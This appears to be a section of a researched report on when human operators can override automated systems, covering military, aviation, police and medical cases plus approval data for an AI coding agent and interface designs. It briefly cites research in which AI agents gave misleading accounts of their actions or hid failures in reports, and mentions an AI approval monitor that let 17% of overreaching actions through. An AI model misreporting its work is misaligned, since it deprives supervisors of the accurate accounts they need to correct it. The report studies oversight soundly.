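Well-practised operators can still fail to override a machine if they have too little time or no working control. Accident investigators reconstruct what operators saw and did, so their findings can show which of the five steps failed: noticing a problem, judging that the machine is wrong, deciding to act, having the means to act, or acting in time.

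### Patriot missiles in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the software used very broad criteria for such missiles. The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had broken down.

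The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority and the means to hold back, but little reason to doubt the classification. Their training had taught them to recognise threats but not false alarms. The equipment that should have linked them to headquarters was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. The override therefore failed at the second step, which is judging that the machine is wrong. The ministry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but they had good reason not to wait because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

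Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed an incoming missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the crew to bring their launchers from standby to ready. The software was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, though nobody had given an order to fire. Taking the launchers off standby meant the battery no longer needed a human action to shoot and would fire unless someone stopped it.

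The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about nine false alarms, as many as the missiles engaged. This comparison is rough because many flights never came near a battery. Still, a crew that knew these odds would have had a reason, apart from the radar data, to hesitate before firing. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

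### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, reacted by pushing the nose down. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch.

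Boeing had not described MCAS in the manual it gave to pilots. In the Indonesian crash, the captain countered the software more than 20 times before he handed the controls to his first officer, who then lost control of the aircraft. The pilots had noticed the problem and were plainly willing to override the machine. They could have done so lastingly with two switches between the seats, which cut power to the motor that MCAS was using. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, used those switches and landed safely. The crew that crashed had no explanation that pointed them to the switches, and they also had to deal with several other warnings caused by the faulty sensor.

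After that crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines about the switches, and the Ethiopian crew used them. By then the plane was flying so fast that the force of air on the tail made the manual trim wheel, the remaining way to raise the nose, too hard to turn. The data suggest that the pilots switched the power back on to use the electric motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at high power. Slowing down earlier might have kept the wheel usable, but the means of override still worked only within a range of speeds.

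Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond quickly if MCAS went wrong. A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulations had left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing had in effect treated human override as a safety feature without testing it in the conditions where pilots would need it.

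### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and had doubts about it, and ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches. So he had something to compare the machine's output with, unlike the first Patriot crew. He also had minutes to think and needed only a telephone to act. His formal authority was small, since he could only advise the people above him, but his effective authority that night may have been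 very large.

He said afterwards that he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even. An officer who used the same reasoning during a small but real attack would have been disastrously wrong. Most of what is known about his thinking comes from interviews he gave years later, and nobody can say what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the warning. The case shows that an expert with independent evidence can override a machine's high-confidence warning under great pressure, but not how often people in his position would do so.

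### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The head of US Central Command told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but the Pentagon hadn't released its findings by late November, when O'Connor (2026) wrote *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Explanations of the strike therefore rest mostly on accounts from unnamed officials.

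The accounts agree on the origin of the error. US records listed the site as a military facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base since at least 2017. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the internal review. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The outdated entry then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

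The accounts differ on whether anyone received a warning. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag stale records, though it isn't clear why. If so, they made an omission error, taking the absence of a warning to mean that the data were sound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that account is right, people overrode correct warnings, and more deference to the software might have saved the children.

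Both reports could be true if they concern different programs or different people. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that such platforms include functions to flag the age of data and prompt further checks. It argues that if the system did use outdated data, someone had failed to configure it properly.

Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. After the strike, Palantir added features that check for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already found some. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier.

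In March, Albergotti (2026) blamed people alone in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reporting that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school that an internet search could have revealed. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing old and new images, they would have had little reason to doubt the record. This is compatible with Bloomberg's later report, since people can create an error and then miss a chance to catch it by trusting software that passes it on.

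#### Who decided, and how long they had

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg didn't report that software had ordered the attack, and Harici, a Turkish news site, adds that only a senior officer could approve a target for the strike list. These accounts concern only formal authority. An officer who approves a recommendation without seeing that the evidence is ten years old can formally decide to attack a school without ever considering whether to attack one.

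Time was short in Minab because of the number of targets, a different reason than in the Patriot cases. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that reviewers' windows for checking such targets are "exceedingly small". But the school was at a fixed location, and according to Albergotti, the US had probably had the compound on a list compiled over decades, so there was probably time to check it before the strikes began. If a fresh check of each of 1,000 targets took an hour, ten people could finish in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need 25. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the site before the launch. A specialist might still have missed the error, but the school had its own website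 and appeared on Google Maps.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It is still unclear which step of the override failed. If reviewers saw no sign of a problem, they needed better information, but that would have changed little if commanders dismissed the warnings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military completed two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week, but its leaders then held off for months on ordering the third, an intelligence review that helps to explain what happened.

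### A risk score that officers could only raise

Accidents are a poor guide to how often people override machines, because nobody investigates the days when an override worked or wasn't needed. Records of routine use include those days too.

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer completes a questionnaire about the case, and the software assigns a risk level that helps determine what protection the woman receives. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a group that examines algorithms, officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases.

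The rules partly explain why that figure looks like near-total deference. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it unchanged and was recorded as agreeing.

The journalists Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings, in which the VioGén software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This doesn't establish that officers deferred to 55 mistakes, because a large low-risk group can have more deaths than a small group at higher risk. Suppose 90,000 women get a low score and one in 2,000 of them is killed, while 10,000 get a higher score and one in 250 is killed. There are then 45 deaths in the first group and 40 in the second, even though the software correctly identified a group whose risk was eight times as high. An officer could have prevented the 45 deaths only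 if something distinguished those women from the other 89,955 with low scores.

Successful overrides are also hard to detect from outcomes. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and the added police protection prevents harm, the record looks the same as if the original level had been right.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI coding agents produce far more records of human decisions, because they may request permission many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, normally needs approval before it changes files or runs commands that could have side effects. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of its permission requests.

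Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to each one. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do harm. The user then meets a harmful request about once every ten working days. Spending 15 seconds on each request takes 25 minutes a day, or a little over four hours for every harmful request. Checking everything therefore wastes time if the harm takes an hour to repair, but is worthwhile if the agent could delete a customer database. However, the prompt for that deletion may look much like the others.

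Many users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different levels of experience. In the table, a turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions were all approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
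| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users move from approving single actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it would mean that automatic approval isn't the same as giving up control. But some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals, because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

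Not every interruption is an override, either. In about a third, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. Other interruptions happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. A fall in interventions is also ambiguous. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have deferred more, or there may have been less to correct.

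Interrupting an agent works only if the damage is reversible or slow. When a user has turned on automatic approval, the agent acts first and the user finds out afterwards, which is about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

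Interviews with experienced developers who supervise coding agents give some idea of how they come to approve the agents' work (Dhanorkar and colleagues, summarised by Mitchell and colleagues). To save time, the developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Some relied too much on the agent when it wrote in a programming language new to them.

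These shortcuts make sense, because reading a plan takes a minute and a failed test is a good reason to reject the code. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, and a plan is the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their actions or wrote reports that concealed failures. Developers who check the plan carefully may therefore be judging an inaccurate account of the work instead of the work itself. Interviews can't show how many errors developers missed this way.

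### What a useful record would contain

A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether a person is supervising an agent well or not at all. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. A supervisor who examines every request and one who clicks "no" at random 7% of the time could both approve about 930.

| | Examines each request | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 45 of 50 | 3 or 4 of 50 |
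| Harmless requests rejected | 25 of 950 | 66 or 67 of 950 |
| All requests approved | 93% | 93% |

In the notation of the break-even calculation, where a is the machine's accuracy, and c and f are the shares of its errors and of its correct proposals that the person overturns, the rejection rate is

(1 − a)·c + a·f

The log gives only this total, which can result from a high c and a low f, as with the first supervisor, or from equal values of both, as with the second. To tell these cases apart, someone has to determine afterwards which requests were harmful, at least for a random sample that includes approved ones. Reviewing only the rejections would reveal false alarms but none of the errors that were approved. An employer can also measure c directly by planting errors.

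Even then, the record wouldn't fully separate judgment from deference, since a supervisor who approves harmless requests without reading them also makes the right decision. The log would also need to include what she opened, how long she spent on it relative to its length, and ideally what she would have decided before seeing the proposal. Time alone is weak evidence, because an expert may recognise a safe command at a glance and a distracted user may leave a prompt on the screen for ten minutes. For the Minab strike, the equivalent would be a record of who saw the date of the imagery, whether a warning appeared and who dismissed it.

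In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" in which a second AI model takes over approvals from the user and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic tested that model on real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the model let 17% of them through. The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how many of these actions a user would have stopped, so it's unclear whether replacing the user made the agent safer.

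## Which interfaces help people notice errors and override them?

If staff approve nearly everything an AI agent does, their employer can automate the approvals, as Anthropic's auto mode does. The employer can also improve the display staff see before they decide, which may help them notice an error or judge a proposal, and the controls they have afterwards, which may let them act on that judgment in time. Most such designs have drawbacks, often because they slow people down or make them suspicious enough to reject correct advice.

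### Showing the situation or recommending an action

A status display shows what is happening and leaves the person to decide how to respond, while a command display recommends what to do. The best-known comparison of the two involved pilots flying in icing conditions.

Ice on the wings or tail changes how an aircraft flies, often before the crew can tell. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots. Of these, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, although pilots can't see some surfaces, such as the tail. The right response depends on where the ice is. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but this can make a tail stall worse.

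In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches in a simulator, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had neither. The information was right 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues, whose figures don't separate the two displays, report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

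If those rates apply whatever the aid's accuracy, an aid that is right in a share a of cases prevents more stalls than it causes only if

18a + 89(1 − a) < 30, that is, a > 59/71 ≈ 83%.

At 70%, pilots with an aid would stall about 39% of the time, more often than pilots without one.

Wrong information did more harm with the command display, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But a status display leaves the pilot to work out the response, which takes time. Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, thought a command display might be better for a problem as urgent as a stall, even if it sometimes led to the wrong action. The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, too few to establish how large the difference between the displays is.

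*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm that had a similar result. Some participants steered by an orange line that marked the correct path, while others used an autopilot that followed the line. In the seventh trial, wrong coordinates led the line into a table. The autopilot had produced better results in routine trials, but the people who steered by the line performed only slightly worse when the line was wrong.

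Removing the recommendation may not solve the problem, though. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues studied a simulated task of managing uninhabited vehicles. People seemed to study the additional information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one.

Designers can instead keep the recommendation and add a view of the situation it concerns. In another experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of trials, then directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had a side view of the traffic as well as the ordinary radar view from above. They did slightly better than the others in routine work and much better when the aid first failed.

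The result is encouraging because participants faced wrong advice from a system that had always been right, a failure that the stuck-valve experiment in the nuclear simulator did not include. But the side view showed exactly what controllers needed to catch this error. Other errors might require a different view, and a designer would have to anticipate them.

### Showing the machine's reasoning

Researchers call a machine transparent if people can see what it is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, charts also showed how the program had scored each vehicle, so students could see whether it had overlooked something, such as rain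 on the route.

With the charts, students accepted about 91% of the correct recommendations, compared with 86% without them. They rejected 73% of the wrong ones, compared with 72% without the charts. Together, these changes added about four correct choices per 100 missions. The charts also made decisions about a second faster and raised students' trust in the program. So transparency helped mainly by leading students to accept more correct recommendations, and it barely changed how often they overrode wrong ones. Without the charts, students did about as well as they had during practice with no program (83% correct).

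Other studies found that transparency can make overrides less likely. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people who saw more of the machine's reasoning rejected fewer wrong recommendations and became worse at telling good advice from bad. An explanation gives people a reason to agree with the machine as well as something to check.

Which effect is stronger may depend on how hard the explanation is to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five experiments in which 731 people tried to solve a maze with a simulated AI. It argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefits. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which proposes defences against manipulative chatbots, the explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the maze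 alone. This fits the expense claims example, where checking is worthwhile only if it takes little enough effort. For the agent that pays invoices, a link to the original invoice with the amount highlighted would probably help a supervisor more than a paragraph on why the payment is correct.

#### Explanations for nuclear operators

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency. In one study it covers, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In two of them, the control-room screens displayed each automatic device's activity beside the component it controlled. These displays made the work feel less demanding, sped up operators' responses to faults and helped them detect abnormal readings.

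In the third experiment, an automatic agent started up the whole plant, and two separate displays showed its current step, planned actions and history. The displays had no clear benefit. Operators noticed fewer abnormal readings and checked the plant's data less, perhaps because they were watching the agent instead. This setup is the closest of the three to supervising an AI agent through a running log of its work. But the experiment changed both the automation and where the information appeared, so it can't show which change mattered.

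#### Explanations before the work starts

People can also learn how a machine works before they use it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told 72 students which factors a ship-navigation aid considered when it recommended a turn. The students followed the aid more often than participants in an earlier experiment had, and kept a safer distance from other ships. The aid was right 87.5% of the time, so following it was usually wise. But the researchers had also changed the aid to consider the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, so the explanation may not account for the whole improvement.

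### Showing how sure the machine is

A machine that reports its confidence in each case could direct people's attention to the cases that need checking. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and a decision aid for icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

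The display also had a drawback. Tatasciore and colleagues report that a common strategy among these pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, although some of it was right.

Confidence labels didn't help the students who chose vehicles. About half of them saw a label with each recommendation, either "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). They rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the lower label and 64% with the higher one. They also accepted less of the correct advice when it had the lower label (87%, against 91% with the higher one), and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence ratings either.

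Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than its opposite, so rejecting it without checking is a mistake. A label helps only if it prompts people to check and the check finds the error. The pilots may have benefited more because they could feel how the aircraft responded and had time to change course.

A confidence figure also can't reveal an error the machine has no sign of, such as an outdated record it treats as current. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) therefore recommend showing the data a machine is using alongside other information about the world, so that people can see mismatches the machine has missed. For the school in Minab, that could have meant showing the target record's date next to a recent satellite image.

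### Asking for the person's answer first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system to make people think before they accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was right 75% of the time. In one version, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. Other participants got the suggestion immediately, with an explanation.

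| Help from the AI | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion with explanation | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, it made almost no difference. By rough arithmetic, when the AI was right, people in the forcing versions chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who got an immediate suggestion. So people lost some of the gain from resisting bad advice because they used good advice less well.

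The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer works better than waiting. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". People tended to handle the AI's errors worst with the designs they preferred and trusted, so a company that chooses an interface by user ratings could easily pick the wrong one.

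Cognitive forcing has since had less success in medicine. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

#### A failing AI and 40 heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether recording an answer first helps when an AI system gradually breaks down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, which they were told had been 96% accurate in validation. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

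Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and recorded their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten, where random guessing would have given 50%. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so participants overrode 58% of its answers on those sounds.

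Recording an answer before seeing the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing, made no significant difference to accuracy overall (p = 0.716). In the last block of ten sounds, people who recorded an answer first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the groups varied across the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the evidence that forcing did harm is weak. Judging by the spread of the scores, a gap as large as the last block's would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the groups were equally good. By the same estimate, forcing is unlikely to have raised accuracy in that block by more than about two percentage points.

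The recorded first answers help explain the failure. These answers didn't become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so participants must often have had the right answer and dropped it when the AI disagreed. Participants did become less confident in their first answers. Their trust in the AI also fell, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy may have led participants to question their own judgment instead of the AI.

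Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said so. The published procedure mentions no feedback on the answers, so participants probably had to infer the decline from how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80% of the sounds and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, they disagree in a share

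0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)

of them. That is 2.6 sounds in ten when the AI is 90% accurate, 4.4 at 60%, 5 at 50% and 8 at 0%. The first drop adds only about two disagreements in ten sounds, which is easy to miss, but eight in ten ought to be obvious to anyone who counts. A program could do the counting and warn the hospital. It would need doctors' unaided answers to do so, and cognitive forcing provides them. This may be a better reason to collect the answers than any hope that doctors will stick to them.

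#### How far the result extends

The trial is small, and 46% of the participants had no professional experience. It found no effect of experience, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule out an advantage. The participants had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and order more tests. The AI's accuracy fell quickly, and everyone saw the accuracy levels in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later results.

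On the last ten sounds, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The mismatch could have confused people, but it probably doesn't explain most of the fall in accuracy, because participants' first answers to these mismatched pairs were not significantly worse than before.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. On the first ten sounds, people using the AI failed the first standard, scoring 81% against the AI's 90%. On the other 30, they beat the AI but did worse than people working without it. A hospital that introduces such a system has to decide which standard it cares about, because a design that encourages overrides improves results when the AI is failing but worsens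 them when it is performing well.

Recording an answer first also takes time. That may still be worthwhile if making their own diagnoses helps doctors keep their skills, but this trial didn't test whether it does.

### Making the machine present alternatives

Many decisions have no right answer that can be checked later. For these, an AI agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, or set out the best case for each option.

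The experiments with meals and heart sounds tested the first idea only on questions with right answers. That idea may help little with judgment calls, since analysts in the coin-flip study often gave up a view they had already stated. But that study didn't test the idea, because it didn't assign anyone to state a view first. It didn't test the second idea either, because its agent had instructions to argue for one side.

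*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) proposes a system that would keep rival diagnoses visible to doctors, along with the evidence that would distinguish them. The system could prompt a doctor to check something but would never declare her reasoning adequate, since that judgment should remain hers. The paper includes a plan for testing the system but no results.

A related design does have some experimental support. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which software split a data analysis into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit. This helped users verify and steer the results. In the coin-flip study, such an interface might have shown "productivity means yield per hectare" as a choice the analyst could change, instead of leaving it as a line in finished code.

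In all of these designs, the agent still has some influence over which alternatives the person considers, so the manager choosing a supplier would also need access to the full list.

### The means to act

Jalaeian and colleagues drew up 14 design guidelines from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners. One of these, "defer to people", is that people must be able to take full control of the machine and must have help resisting its influence when it is wrong.

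A system can give people the power to override it without protecting their independent judgment, or the reverse. The Nottingham mammography readers could already overrule the software on every image, but it still influenced what they found, so a stop button would not have helped. The crew of the first 737 MAX that crashed repeatedly resisted the software without managing to stop it for good, and a prompt to think for themselves would not have solved that problem.

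#### Stopping the machine

A stop control should let a supervisor halt only the actions that are causing the problem. The supervisor of the invoice agent should be able to hold one payment, or all payments to one supplier. She also needs to know whether the agent will stay stopped. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a display always show the machine's current mode, what it does in that mode and what would make it switch to another. The second Patriot crew needed this information because, in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough to let the battery fire.

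The machine can also interrupt the person. The heuristics rank displays by how assertive they are, from showing neutral information, through recommending an action, to blocking the user's work or taking over. Designers should use the least assertive display the situation allows, because a misleading message does more harm when it is forceful. A prompt that the user must answer before continuing is fairly assertive, and frequent prompts like this can cause approval fatigue.

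#### Reversible steps and enough time

Delaying an action can give people time to cancel it. Suppose the supervisor discovers half of the agent's wrong payments within an hour and 90% within a day. If the company holds each payment for an hour before it leaves the account, she can cancel half of the wrong ones. Holding payments for a day lets her cancel 90%, but suppliers get their money a day later. The company could use the longer hold only for large payments or new suppliers.

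Greengrass adopts a similar principle for medicine. Doctors should be able to detect and correct an AI system's error without disproportionate effort, and an unnoticed error shouldn't be able to trigger a serious action by itself. The second condition matters most where the other designs are weakest, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error.

How much time a person has to act also depends on their other work. According to Jalaeian and colleagues, the workload should allow people to do the task, if necessary, without relying fully on the automation. The loan officer with 400 proposed decisions a day has too much work for that, however good her screen is.

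#### Handing over unfinished work

Stopping a machine leaves someone with a half-finished job. If a supervisor halts an invoice agent after 60 of 200 payments, she needs a list of which payments have gone out, which are waiting and which the agent flagged as uncertain. Without it, she may pay some suppliers twice and miss others.

Greengrass describes a subtler problem with handovers between doctors. A summary can preserve the facts but leave out the doubts, the alternatives and the findings that would reopen the question. The next doctor may then treat a provisional diagnosis as settled. Greengrass proposes passing on the open questions together with the conclusions.

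These recommendations about controls and handovers are plausible, and the accidents show how much a missing or badly designed control can matter. But Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their heuristics still need testing in practice. Accidents also can't show which stop or undo design works best, because each involves only the design that failed.

### Which designs have professionals tested?

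In van de Merwe and colleagues' review of transparency, 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise. Only four used people with relevant expertise, who in two cases were ordinary car drivers. The evidence on the other designs is similarly uneven.

| Design | Evidence from professionals | Evidence from other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Status display instead of a command | Wrong information did less harm to pilots | Steering by a guide line limited the harm in a robotic-arm task |
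| View of the raw situation beside the advice | People with air traffic control experience handled the first failure much better | None described here |
| Machine's reasoning | Helped nuclear operators beside each component, but not on separate displays for a plant-wide agent | Students accepted more correct advice but rejected no more wrong advice |
| Machine's confidence | Instructor pilots had fewer stalls | No overall benefit for students |
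| Own answer first | No overall benefit for physicians and final-year medical students | Online workers resisted more wrong advice with forcing designs in general |
| Stop, undo and handover controls | Design guidance and accident reports | None described here |

Confidence displays seemed useless and cognitive forcing seemed promising in studies of students and online workers, but neither result held with more expert participants. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not be the reason. The pilots' aircraft reacted to their choices within seconds, whereas a recorded heart sound gives no sign that a diagnosis was wrong.

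The evidence best supports showing people the situation itself alongside the machine's recommendation. This helped people with relevant experience catch wrong advice with little harm to routine work, and it is consistent with the icing results. It is also the hardest design to apply to AI agents that work with text and code, because no single picture shows the state of a software project or a supplier search the way a side view shows an aircraft's height.

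Even the tests with professionals used simulators or recordings. The heart-sound trial lasted hours at most, and the icing studies covered a few dozen approaches. None of these tests shows whether people still look at an extra display after a year in which it has almost never revealed an error.

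## Which roles, training and rules keep human override real?

An extra display helps only people who look at it. Whether they look depends partly on how their employer organises the work: which actions need approval, how many machines one person watches, what that person is accountable for and how they were trained. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly with older kinds of automation.

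### Approval or veto

Human factors researchers call it management by consent when automation needs a person's approval before it acts (level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale), and management by exception when it acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time (level 6). In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, and most often gave control as the reason. They leaned towards management by exception when time was short, their workload was high or the task mattered little.

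In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared management by consent with management by exception and manual control. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones, with a decision aid that was always right for some of them and right 95% of the time for the others. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with the worry that a distracted supervisor will fail to veto an action in time.

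Requiring human approval can fail too. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which the automation needed their consent. Each descent contained a conflict, either because an instruction from air traffic control had incompatible goals or because the flight computers were about to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots often didn't detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the computers were about to do more than the pilots expected.

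Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the automation will do. The invoice agent's supervisor would have the same difficulty if she approved "update supplier's address" and, under that approval, the agent also changed the supplier's bank account. If the prompt listed every record the agent would change, she would at least have the chance to object.

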